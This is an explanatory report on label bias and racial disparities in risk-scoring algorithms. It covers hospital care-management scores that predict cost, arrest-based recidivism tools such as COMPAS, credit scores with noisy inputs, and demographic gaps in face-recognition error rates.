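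Comparing selection rates alone would have given the wrong answer because Black patients were much sicker on average, with 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically selected, which could have made the algorithm seem to favor them.

### Why better prediction doesn't help

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A perfect forecast of $8,000 then means four conditions for a White patient and five for a Black patient. A hospital that selects everyone above $8,000 in effect requires Black patients to be sicker. More data or a better model can't fix this, because the forecast is already perfect.

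A less accurate spending forecast might be fairer. A model that used only the number of conditions each patient had would give the same score to a Black patient and a White patient with five conditions each. It would overestimate the Black patient's spending and underestimate the White patient's, but it would rank them equally by need. Adding race to the model would correct the spending forecasts and rank the Black patient below the White patient. Adding last year's spending could do the same without using race, and the real algorithm's inputs included it.

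The lower spending has several possible causes. Even with insurance, poorer patients may have trouble getting to a clinic, leaving work or finding child care. The relationship between doctor and patient also matters. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, in which patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black. Their own study did not measure how much each cause contributed. Whatever the cause, the score understates Black patients' need as long as less is spent on them for the same illness.

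### A formal definition

Let *R* be the risk score, *C* the patient's later spending (the label) and *H* the patient's need for care (the true outcome). Calibration for spending means that, at every score *r*,

E[*C* | *R* = *r*, Black] = E[*C* | *R* = *r*, White],

where E means the expected, or average, value. The score is biased as a measure of need if, at some score,

E[*H* | *R* = *r*, Black] ≠ E[*H* | *R* = *r*, White].

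A badly built model could also produce the second result, even with a good label. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) separate model error from label bias by considering the best possible prediction of the label. In the hospital's case this is *R*\* = E[*C* | *X*, race], the expected spending for a patient with inputs *X* and a given race. If Black and White patients with the same *R*\* still differ in expected need, the label is biased. The hospital's actual score was close to calibrated for spending, which suggests that most of the illness gap came from the label.

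Developers often respond to unequal accuracy across groups by adding race to the model or fitting a separate model for each group. This can help if the labels are sound, but Mhasawade and colleagues show that when the labels are biased, fitting them more closely for each group can introduce unfairness on the true outcome. A developer who checks the result against the same labels will see the closer fit but not the unfairness.

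### Choosing what to predict

Spending was a reasonable choice. The programs exist partly to save money, insurers already record costs, and sicker patients do usually cost more. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms in 2016, it also judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. But care management saves money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in the hospital, and it can increase spending on primary care and help at home.

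Obermeyer and colleagues therefore trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method and leaving out race. One predicted total spending, another predicted avoidable spending (on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They tested the models on patients left out of the training data and compared the 3% with the highest scores under each model.

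| Label used for training | Black share of top group | Share of all spending in top group | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total spending nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The patients in the new group would account for less of the total spending but almost as much of the avoidable spending, which is the part the program has the best chance of reducing. A model that predicted avoidable spending directly captured more of it than either of the other two, and also selected more Black patients than the model for total spending.

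The designers' choice of label therefore has large racial consequences, even when every option looks reasonable. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a later study meant to make that choice easier to check, reports that a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased of the same three labels.

A label can also mislead by being too narrow. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) describes the Framingham Risk Score, which doctors used to decide who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs. The score predicted coronary heart disease reasonably well in Black patients, but it left out heart failure, which was more common among Black people. It could therefore understate their overall cardiovascular risk. A later American Heart Association calculator,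 PREVENT, also predicts heart failure.

### Could doctors correct the score?

The hospital based enrollment on both the algorithm's scores and the judgment of doctors, who received information from patients' medical records and could consider need directly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each score level, keeping the same enrollment rate at each level.

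The doctors therefore corrected at most a small part of the bias, and even that difference could easily have been chance (*P* = 0.83). A much larger correction was possible, since choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the Black share of enrollees to 26.9%. Practical matters such as where a patient received primary care also affected enrollment, and their effect can't be separated from that of doctors' judgment in these figures.

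### What the manufacturer did

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together, the researchers and the company kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement was expected because the new label included health, but the experiment showed that the company could make a large correction without redesigning the whole system.

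The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the algorithm as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. New York regulators told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." The model did predict cost well, but hospitals were using its forecasts to decide who needed care.

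The corrected version may never have reached customers. In February 2024, Ziad Obermeyer told a US Senate hearing that he had worked unpaid with the company to rebuild the algorithm, but did not know whether it was selling the new version or the original. According to the hearing record, the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), he also said that no company using cost-predicting algorithms of this kind had publicly disavowed them. The committee's chairman suggested that they were still discriminating against 100 million patients. Obermeyer did not confirm that number, but said he believed the algorithms were still in use and had seen no evidence that they had been withdrawn. His written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), states more firmly that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today."

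Cost-based scores are probably still in use, but the evidence for 2025 and 2026 is weaker, and the extent of their use is unknown. Coots and colleagues, in a health review published in a 2025 journal volume, call selecting patients by predicted cost "a common strategy", but they cite the 2019 study for this. Optum's undated page *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk* advertises a product that finds people "who will benefit most" from health programs and can forecast spending. The page does not state which label the current risk score uses or how many hospitals rely on the score.

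Other labels are in use. Maryland gives primary care practices a monthly score for each patient's chance of an avoidable hospital stay or emergency visit. Goetschius, Barefoot and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Score Specifications and Codebook for The Hilltop Institute's Pre- Models*, report that the state's models covered about 350,000 Medicare patients in its primary care program and 1.4 million people in Medicaid managed care as of January 2026. A large program can therefore rank patients without predicting their total costs, but the replacement label may still be biased, because hospital visits also depend on access to care.

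### Is a count of conditions the right measure?

The hospital study measured the illness gap largely by counting chronic conditions, and that count is itself a proxy for need. A condition usually enters the record only after a patient sees a doctor who diagnoses it. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that clinicians' judgment and limited resources can affect recorded diagnoses. The count also gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as kidney failure.

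If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the count of diagnosed conditions understates those patients' need, and the real gap is larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues found. Black patients in the study did have fewer outpatient visits than white patients, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9, despite being sicker on average. If doctors instead diagnosed Black patients more readily, the gap could look too large, but that would not explain their worse blood pressure and blood sugar readings. Those readings don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, although someone still has to order the tests, and they make the finding of bias much stronger than the count alone could.

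The same problem can affect a model built to predict illness rather than spending. Coots and colleagues give the example of diabetes. A label based on blood tests as well as past diagnoses probably captures who has the disease. A label based only on past diagnoses would miss more cases among people with poor access to care, and a model trained on it could underestimate their risk. Replacing costs with diagnoses can therefore reduce label bias without removing it.

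### Need and benefit

Even a perfect measure of illness would not tell a hospital whom its program would help most. For a patient with features *x*, the expected benefit is

*B*(*x*) = E[health with the program − health without it | *X* = *x*].

Nobody can observe how the same patient would do both with and without extra care. Hospitals avoid this problem by assuming that the sickest patients benefit most, so they only have to predict need. Obermeyer and colleagues state this assumption openly, but it can be wrong. Nurses may be able to do little for someone with very advanced disease and a great deal for someone less ill whose diabetes is out of control.

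The hospital study shows that equally sick patients had unequal access to the program, which is a serious problem if the program works. The researchers' checks ruled out a large effect of the program on the health measures during the year they examined. They needed this result because a program that quickly improved the health of high-scoring patients would have distorted the comparison between scores and illness. But it also means that the study offers little evidence about who would gain more if more Black patients enrolled, or about how much benefit patients have lost through unequal access.

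Maryland's model rests on the same assumption about benefit. Goetschius and colleagues note that earlier programs for patients at high risk of hospitalization reduced avoidable hospital stays among Medicaid patients but not Medicare patients. Patients with the same risk may therefore benefit differently, and the benefit could also vary by race.

Predicting benefit directly can also put Black patients at a disadvantage. Coots and colleagues discuss a lung cancer model that estimates how many years of life a person would gain from screening. Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income and where people live. A model that takes this into account may predict fewer years gained for a Black patient even if screening is just as likely to find a treatable cancer. Coots and colleagues treat this as a risk of label bias, which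 is the right description if the hospital wants to know how well screening works against cancer. If the hospital wants to maximize years of life, the forecast may be accurate, and the objection is to the goal, because it gives lower priority to people whose life expectancy is already shorter.

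## When arrests stand in for crimes, how much of the racial gap is real?

Suppose a court releases 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 300 in each group commit another crime within two years. Police arrest 50% of the reoffenders in Group A and 80% of those in Group B, so the records show new arrests for 15% of Group A and 24% of Group B. A risk score calibrated to arrests in each group would show a nine-point gap, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. If everyone had the same 30% chance of reoffending, each person would score 15% in Group A and 24% in Group B. A court that jailed people who scored above 20% would then jail all of Group B and none of Group A.

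The missed crimes distort audits as well. An auditor who has only arrest records counts everyone without a new arrest as a non-reoffender. In Group A, those 850 people include 150 hidden offenders, and in Group B the 760 include 60. Now take a different tool that treats the groups exactly alike, flagging 60% of the people who reoffend and 20% of those who don't. If police catch flagged and unflagged reoffenders equally often, the auditor gets these figures:

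| | True rate in both groups | Measured in Group A | Measured in Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 56% | 28% | 45% |

The auditor would conclude that the tool is too harsh on Group A, because its flags seem to be wrong much more often for that group. If a developer responded by lowering Group A's scores, that would create a real bias against Group B, whose members are already arrested more often for the same behavior.

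In practice, nobody knows the true values of figures like the 50% and the 80%. Researchers can calculate how much those values would matter and look for evidence of crime outside the arrest records.

### Hidden reoffenders in Broward County

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out how ProPublica's findings about COMPAS would change if police had missed some reoffenders. Their method is a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates a result under different assumptions about something nobody has measured. Here the unknown is the share of a group who reoffended without an arrest:

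α = true reoffending rate − recorded rearrest rate.

To keep the analysis simple, they assumed that every arrest was correct and that police had caught every Black reoffender, so α applies only to White defendants. Setting α to 0.12 raises the White reoffending rate from 39% to 51%, the same as the Black rate. At that value, about 294 of the 1,488 White defendants with no new arrest would have reoffended.

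The effect on the error rates depends on how COMPAS had rated those 294 people. Putting ProPublica's counts into the researchers' formulas gives the following results:

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| White defendants, as measured | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| White, if COMPAS rated all 294 low risk | 29% | 60% | 59% |
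| White, if it rated them like White defendants with a new arrest | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| White, if it rated all 294 higher risk | 5% | 37% | 94% |

The gaps in error rates can't both narrow, and under most assumptions at least one widens. The gap in false positive rates narrows only if COMPAS rated fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders higher risk, and the gap in false negative rates narrows only if it rated more than 52% of them higher risk. If the share is between 23% and 52%, both gaps widen.

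This result contradicts a common reading of Chouldechova's identity, that COMPAS had unequal error rates only because the groups had unequal rearrest rates. Assuming equal reoffending doesn't change the scores, and COMPAS rated 59% of Black defendants and 35% of White defendants higher risk. When two groups reoffend equally often, a tool can have equal error rates only if it flags the same share of each, so COMPAS's error rates would still have been unequal.

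Calibration, the main evidence in COMPAS's favor, is also sensitive to missed crimes. Fogliato and colleagues found that COMPAS could fail a standard test of calibration by race at an α of 0.04, and would fail at about 0.07 whatever scores the undetected reoffenders had. Missed crimes could also explain why a tool looks biased. A model the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing records seemed to overstate White offenders' risk compared with Black offenders', but it would have passed a calibration test if police had missed as few as 6.9% of White reoffenders and no Black ones.

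None of this shows that Black and White defendants in Broward County reoffended equally often. Police surely missed reoffenders in both groups, so the direction of the change depends on how many they missed in each and how COMPAS had rated those people. The arrest data can't supply those numbers. When Fogliato and colleagues tried to estimate them with two standard methods, one implied that 13% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest and the other implied 55%. Both methods require assumptions the researchers thought unlikely to hold.

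### Drug crimes

The evidence that arrests misstate racial differences in crime is strongest for drugs, including drugs other than marijuana, the best-known case. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2014 Brookings Institution analysis of surveys in which White people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for a drug offense. Mayson cites research in which White and Hispanic college students used illegal drugs more than Black and Asian students did.

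Surveys like these depend on people admitting to crimes. They can also miss differences in how often people use drugs, or whether they buy and sell them in public, which affect the chance of arrest. A study of Seattle partly avoided this problem by combining survey data with researchers' observations of who was delivering drugs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, report that the study found police had concentrated on certain areas, which led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. They also describe a study in which researchers measured speeding from mobile phone movement and found that police issued tickets at different rates in different neighborhoods, even after adjusting for how much people there were speeding.

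For other minor crimes, researchers have compared what young people say they have done with their contact with police. One such study in three cities, which Mayson cites, found substantial racial differences in police contact among young people who reported similar offending. But in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) point out that self-report data come mainly from young people in a few places, so they are a weak basis for correcting a score used on adults elsewhere.

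These findings matter for risk scores because most arrests are for lower-level offenses, and most tools that courts use predict arrest for any offense. These tools are therefore trained largely on the offenses for which arrest is the least reliable measure of who committed a crime.

### Violent crimes, as victims describe them

The US government's National Crime Victimization Survey provides information about violence that does not come from the police. Its interviewers ask people in a large sample of households whether anyone has attacked or robbed them and what the offender was like. In *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, Beck (2021) compared the answers with national arrest figures. The comparison's "serious" crimes are rape, robbery and aggravated assault, and its wider category adds simple assault, which involves no weapon or serious injury.

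| | Share of population | Share of offenders victims described | Share of offenders in crimes reported to police | Share of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, all nonfatal violence | 12.5% | 28.9% | 34.9% | 33.0% |
| White, all nonfatal violence | 60.4% | 52.2% | 48.3% | 45.9% |
| Black, serious nonfatal violence | 12.5% | 35.9% | 42.8% | 36.1% |
| White, serious nonfatal violence | 60.4% | 43.8% | 40.9% | 38.7% |

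Relative to population, these figures put the Black arrest rate for nonfatal violence at about 3.5 times the White rate. Victims' descriptions of offenders imply that the Black offending rate was about 2.7 times the White rate. For serious violence, the ratios are about 4.5 for arrests and 4.0 for offending, and Beck found no statistically significant difference between either group's share of offenders and its share of arrests. If the descriptions are right, most of the racial gap in arrests for violence reflects a real difference in offending, whatever its social causes.

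The survey leaves out murder and relies on victims' perception of an offender's race or ethnicity, which they could give in only 86% of incidents. Hispanic people made up 21% of those arrested for serious violence but 16% of the offenders victims described, perhaps partly because some victims did not know their attacker was Hispanic. The comparison also covers the whole population, whereas a court's risk score compares people who have already been arrested at least once. The racial gap in reoffending among them could be larger or smaller.

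Arrest figures also depend on whether anyone calls the police. White people were 52% of the violent offenders whom victims described but 46% of those arrested, a statistically significant gap. Among crimes reported to the police, the White share of offenders was 48%, which does not differ significantly from their share of arrests. So the gap seems to arise mostly because crimes by White offenders are reported less often. Mayson had raised this possibility with the example of domestic violence. If White communities report it less, arrests would understate White offending even if police treated every reported case identically.

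For serious crimes, the Black share of offenders is 36% in victims' accounts, 43% in crimes reported to police, and 36% among people arrested. The survey estimates are too imprecise to establish this pattern on their own, but it would fit with crimes by Black offenders being reported to police more often and then leading to arrest less often. Police records support the second half of that explanation.

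### The same crime in Memphis and Nashville

In a 2021 study, Fogliato and colleagues calculated how often violent incidents led to an arrest. They used about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White.

| Offense | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
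| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For every offense examined, police were more likely to arrest White offenders, which is the opposite of the pattern for drugs. The gaps are large for robbery and assault.

Much of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and in 54% around Nashville, where 57% were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, and the racial gap averaged only four percentage points across the 14 core cities in the Tennessee analysis. But Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by White offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit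 had the same effect in Michigan.

Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving less serious crimes when the victim is Black, as is usually the case when the offender is Black. Or residents who distrust the police, often because of past mistreatment, may be less willing to help them identify a suspect. The records provide little evidence about either explanation, since they rarely include the reason a case went unsolved. Differences in how departments record crimes could also contribute.

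The researchers then tried to isolate the effect of race by adjusting for the weapon, the victim's injuries, the location and other details. White offenders were still somewhat more likely to be arrested for robbery and assault. But the estimate varied with the cases included, and in simple assaults and rapes with Black victims, white offenders were less likely to be arrested. The researchers concluded that their model could not support any single figure for the effect of an offender's race, and that earlier studies reporting one probably had the same problem.

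Unlike the victim survey, incident data cover only crimes known to the police, which in 2019 were about two in five violent crimes. They also count most Hispanic people as White, and the 16 states don't represent the country. The data are good evidence that the chance of arrest depends heavily on place and type of crime, but much weaker evidence about how police treat Black and White offenders who are otherwise identical.

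Even so, the variation is a problem for risk scores. Suppose a developer trains one model on arrests from all of Tennessee. An assault in Nashville is about twice as likely to lead to an arrest as one in Memphis, so the model will tend to underestimate the risk of people with characteristics common among Memphis offenders, most of whom are Black. Label bias can therefore make Black defendants' scores too low as well as too high, depending on the crime. Similarly, because few rapes lead to an arrest, a model may rate someone likely to commit rape as safer than someone equally likely to commit aggravated assault.

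A defendant's criminal history has the same defect, because it also includes only the crimes that police solved. As a result, the label and the most important inputs can be wrong in the same direction, which makes the error hard to notice.

### Why adding a neighborhood can make a forecast worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that when the label is biased, giving a model more information can worsen its forecast of crime even though it improves its forecast of arrest. Developers usually give a model all the information they have because they assume that useful facts will improve its predictions and the rest will have no effect, and a biased label can make that assumption wrong.

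Imagine two neighborhoods, North and South, with 1,000 residents each. In both, half the residents have a 60% chance of committing a crime each year and the other half have a 20% chance. Police are more active in North, where they arrest 80% of offenders, compared with 40% in South. After a year, some residents of each neighborhood have an arrest on their record. The table shows what happens in the second year.

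| Neighborhood and record | Commit a crime in year two | Have an arrest in year two |
|---|---|---|
| North, earlier arrest | 50% | 40% |
| North, no earlier arrest | 35% | 28% |
| South, earlier arrest | 50% | 20% |
| South, no earlier arrest | 38% | 15% |

A model that uses only past arrests predicts a 33% chance of arrest for people who have one and 21% for people who don't. This ranks people who are more likely to commit a crime above those who are less likely. Adding the neighborhood makes the model better at predicting arrests, and its scores then match the last column. But it ranks a North resident with no past arrests (28%) above a South resident with one (20%), although the South resident is much more likely to commit a crime.

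This is because what a record shows about someone's behavior depends on how heavily they were policed. A clean record is better evidence of good behavior in North, where police would probably have caught an offender. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people with equally long records. It takes fewer crimes to build up a given number of arrests in a heavily policed neighborhood, so a person there has probably committed fewer crimes than someone with the same record in a lightly policed one. That person is also less likely to commit a crime in the future, but more likely to be arrested again.

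Their condition for leaving out an input compares two correlations. Let *Y* be crime, *Y*′ arrest, *Z* the neighborhood's level of policing and *X* the model's other inputs. The developer should leave out *Z* if, among people with the same *X*, it is correlated with arrest in one direction and with crime in the other:

sign(E[Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*)]) = −sign(E[Cov(*Y*′, *Z* | *X*)]).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. In the example, heavier policing goes with more arrests but slightly less crime among people with the same record. When the two covariances have opposite signs, *Z* moves the score in the wrong direction for predicting crime. The proof uses average squared error to measure accuracy and, in this simple form, assumes that *Z* raises or lowers the predicted chance of arrest by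 a fixed amount. If the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise, the usual advice to include more information generally holds.

Developers can calculate a factor's correlation with arrest from their data, but estimating its correlation with crime requires an assumption. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested several such assumptions using 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest had happened in a heavily policed district. They had real data on rearrests but had to simulate who committed new crimes. The simpler model predicted the simulated crimes better when people from heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record. The larger model did better when people from those districts were sufficiently more likely to offend. The experiment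 can't show which situation is real. Police may patrol a district heavily because it has more crime, or because earlier patrols there produced more arrests.

Hospital data include patients' later illnesses, so they allowed a test without that guesswork. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict spending, using a synthetic version of the data from Obermeyer and colleagues' study. One model used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. However many places the care program had, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it also selected more Black patients.

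This result complicates the case for letting a model use race. Mayson recalls that three arrests meant less for a Black man in New Orleans than for a White man, which suggests that a model with access to race could discount the Black man's record. But it would do so only if its label were sound. A model trained to predict any arrest could instead raise his score, because police in New Orleans arrested Black men constantly.

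### Is arrest for serious violence good enough?

Mayson compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If an event happened more often to Black people in the old data, an accurate model will predict it more often for Black people in the future. She thinks this is true of any method. A judge who relies on experience also generalizes from past cases, but less precisely, so abandoning the software would hide the disparity without removing it. She also doesn't think developers can correct the records, because they generally don't know how far arrests depart from crimes.

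Her argument is most convincing on the choice of label. She argues that courts should stop predicting "any arrest" because the average arrest is for something too minor to reveal much about the risk of serious crime, and because the racial distortion is too great. She is less convincing when she argues that restricting a model's inputs can reduce racial disparity only by making its predictions worse. That is true for predictions of arrest, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that a model that has become worse at predicting arrest may have become better at predicting crime.

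The main alternative to "any arrest" is arrest for a violent crime. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, studied 34,794 federal offenders whom probation officers had scored with a tool called the PCRA at the start of community supervision. A given score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for Black and White offenders. According to a summary from Marquette University Law School, 23% of high-risk Black offenders and 19% of high-risk White offenders had a new arrest for violence, so the tool did not exaggerate Black offenders' risk on that measure. Black offenders had higher scores on average, and criminal history accounted for 66% of the difference.

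These results are evidence of fairness only if violent arrests are a fair measure of violence. Mayson reports that Skeem and Lowenkamp consider such arrests a "valid criterion", free of racial skew in law enforcement. Supporters of this view say that arrests match victims' descriptions, and that in police records Black offenders are no more likely than White offenders to be arrested. They also say that officers have less discretion over arrests for violence than for minor crimes. Mayson takes no position on how much violent offending differs by race, but she calls violent arrest an inexact measure.

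The supporters are probably right about serious violence nationally, since Beck's figures make it unlikely that biased arrests produce most of the racial gap there. But national totals can also match because errors cancel out. For example, Black offenders' crimes may be reported more often but lead to arrest less often once police know about them. Those errors may not cancel in a particular city or for a particular defendant. The label is therefore safest to use within a single jurisdiction, where Fogliato and colleagues generally found smaller racial gaps in arrest rates than across a whole state, at least for simple assault, though many jurisdictions don't have enough data to build their own tool.

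Violence is also rare compared with arrests of all kinds, so it is harder to predict. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission concluded that it could not predict violence accurately enough to justify giving judges the scores. Mayson praises that decision and argues that a court in this position should go without a score rather than use one that predicts some other event because there is more data on it.

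## How does bias arise when the recorded outcomes are correct?

Even if police, lenders and hospitals recorded every outcome correctly, and the outcome occurred equally often in every racial group, a risk score could still work less well for one group. The inputs may be less informative about that group, developers may have fitted the model mostly to data from other groups, or the records may leave out anyone a judge detained or a lender turned down. These problems need different tests, and collecting more data solves only some of them.

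### Noisy inputs

In a hypothetical example, applicants' true creditworthiness averages 600 in each of two groups. A lender sees only a measured value, the true value plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured values that comes from real differences between applicants. It runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measurement.

An applicant measures 700. Part of the 100 points above average is probably luck, and the noisier the measurement, the larger that part is. The best prediction therefore moves the measured value back toward the average:

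prediction = average + reliability × (measured value − average).

Suppose two applicants each have a measured value of 700, and each belongs to a group with an average of 600. If the measure's reliability is 0.8 in the first applicant's group, the prediction is 600 + 0.8 × 100 = 680. If it is 0.5 in the second applicant's group, the prediction is 600 + 0.5 × 100 = 650. A lender with a cutoff of 660 accepts the first applicant and rejects the second.

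Both predictions are right on average, so the scores are calibrated. The harm falls on creditworthy people whose files don't distinguish them from other applicants. Suppose true creditworthiness follows the same bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 50. Then 11.5% of each group has true creditworthiness above 660, but the lender accepts 9% of the group with reliable data and only 4.5% of the group with noisy data.

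Noisy data can also help a group. If two applicants both measure 500, the one with reliable data gets a prediction of 520 and the one with noisy data gets 550, so a lender with a cutoff of 540 would accept only the applicant with noisy data. Noisy data hurts a group mainly when an institution selects a few people well above average.

### Thin credit files

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) looked for this problem in US mortgage lending. They linked TransUnion credit reports for 50 million people from 2009 to 2017 to property records and a marketing dataset, and inferred race from names and addresses. They then checked how well mortgage applicants' VantageScore 3.0 credit scores predicted default over the next two years. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the researchers counted anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity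 loan as having defaulted.

Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which Flores and colleagues had also used for COMPAS. It is the chance that a score rates a randomly chosen person who defaults as riskier than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

The researchers then tested whether a better model could close the gap. They trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. They tried fitting a separate model for each group and reweighting the data so that both groups counted equally, but neither change made much difference. The separate models used similar facts in similar ways, so there were few patterns specific to either group for a model to find.

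Differences in the contents of credit files explained much more, accounting for 46% of the AUC gap between minority and other applicants. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people who had already defaulted or had never had a mortgage. Most of the remaining gap was among people with no past default, perhaps because minority borrowers' incomes are more exposed to sudden shocks.

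Past default is one reason a file is less informative, so this case isn't entirely separate from real differences in default. Those differences can also make random error in scores look like another kind of bias. A score of 650 is above the average for Black people in Bakker and colleagues' data and below the average for White people. If scores contain random error, a Black person with that score is probably somewhat less creditworthy than it indicates, and a White person somewhat more. Blattner and Nelson's simulations show that random error alone can produce unequal default rates at the same score in this way, so it could explain part of the miscalibration that Bakker and colleagues found.

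To estimate the effect on approvals, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how risky borderline applicants were. Banks lend more freely just before examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law meant to make them serve their local communities, and the extra loans go to people they would otherwise have narrowly rejected. From these loans and other data, the researchers estimated that the standard deviation of the random error in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. When they simulated a market with equally precise scores for both groups, the gap in approval rates shrank by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people to whom lending would have made economic sense all along.

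The estimate for approvals depends on a simplified model of lending, which assumes bell curves for risk and error and leaves out interest rates. The study also combines all minorities into one group, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for Black applicants. The evidence that the scores predict less well is stronger, because it comes from observed defaults.

Comparing AUCs by group is a good first test for noisy inputs. It isn't conclusive, because a group whose members have similar risks is harder to rank even with excellent data. Blattner and Nelson accounted for this in their lending model by letting the spread of true risk differ between groups, and still found noisier scores for minority applicants.

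Error rates are harder to interpret. Coots and colleagues describe a lung cancer model that, at the recommended screening threshold of 2%, misses 44% of Hispanic people with the disease and 10% of Black people with it. They attribute the gap to different distributions of risk, which would mean the model isn't the cause. But less informative inputs for Hispanic people could produce the same pattern, since the model would then fail to pick out those at high risk.

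Adding more applicants to the training data would not fix noisy inputs. The lender needs more information about each applicant that helps predict default. Blattner and Nelson tried adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit reports often miss, but the gap between the groups did not shrink.

### Learning mostly from one group

A model can also predict poorly for a group because it was trained on few examples of that group's members. Suppose a clinic tests people from two groups, A and B. In each group, 40% of those tested have a disease and half have a certain symptom. In Group A, the disease affects 60% of people with the symptom and 20% of people without it. In Group B, it affects 40% of people whether or not they have the symptom.

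A developer trains a model on 900 people from Group A and 100 from Group B, with the symptom as its only input. The model predicts a 58% risk for people who have the symptom and 22% for people who don't. These predictions are nearly right for Group A and badly wrong for Group B. If the clinic treats everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, it misses a quarter of the sick people in Group A and half of those in Group B.

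Recruiting more people from Group B until the groups are the same size would change the predictions to 50% and 30%, which are wrong for both groups. The model also needs an input that shows which pattern applies, such as group membership or another symptom that matters in Group B. Checking calibration within each group would reveal the problem if the test data include enough people from the smaller group.

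If the inputs predict the outcome in the same way in both groups, a model can learn that relationship from the larger group. This was roughly true of Blattner and Nelson's credit data. It may also help explain why under-representation did so little damage in the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, which went as far as removing every member of the disadvantaged group from the training data. Under-representation is a more plausible cause of bias when a model has to recognize something that looks different in different groups, such as a face.

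### Face recognition

Face recognition software scores how similar two images are and reports a possible match if the score is above a threshold. It doesn't predict an outcome, but it is useful evidence here because testers know who is in each photograph, so incorrect labels can't explain a racial gap.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, has tested the Cognitec software that police use to search custody photos in the Police National Database. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes searches with photographs of 401 volunteers, mainly actors and extras, against about 180,000 police images divided evenly by sex and among Asian, Black and White people. When the volunteer was in the database, the software ranked the right image first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

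The gaps appeared when the volunteer was not in the database, so the software should have returned nothing. The table shows how often it returned a false match at a threshold of 0.8.

| Person in the photograph | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The figure for White people is about one search, so the exact ratio between the groups means little, but the differences are statistically significant. Almost all of the problem for Black people involved women, which a comparison by race alone would have hidden.

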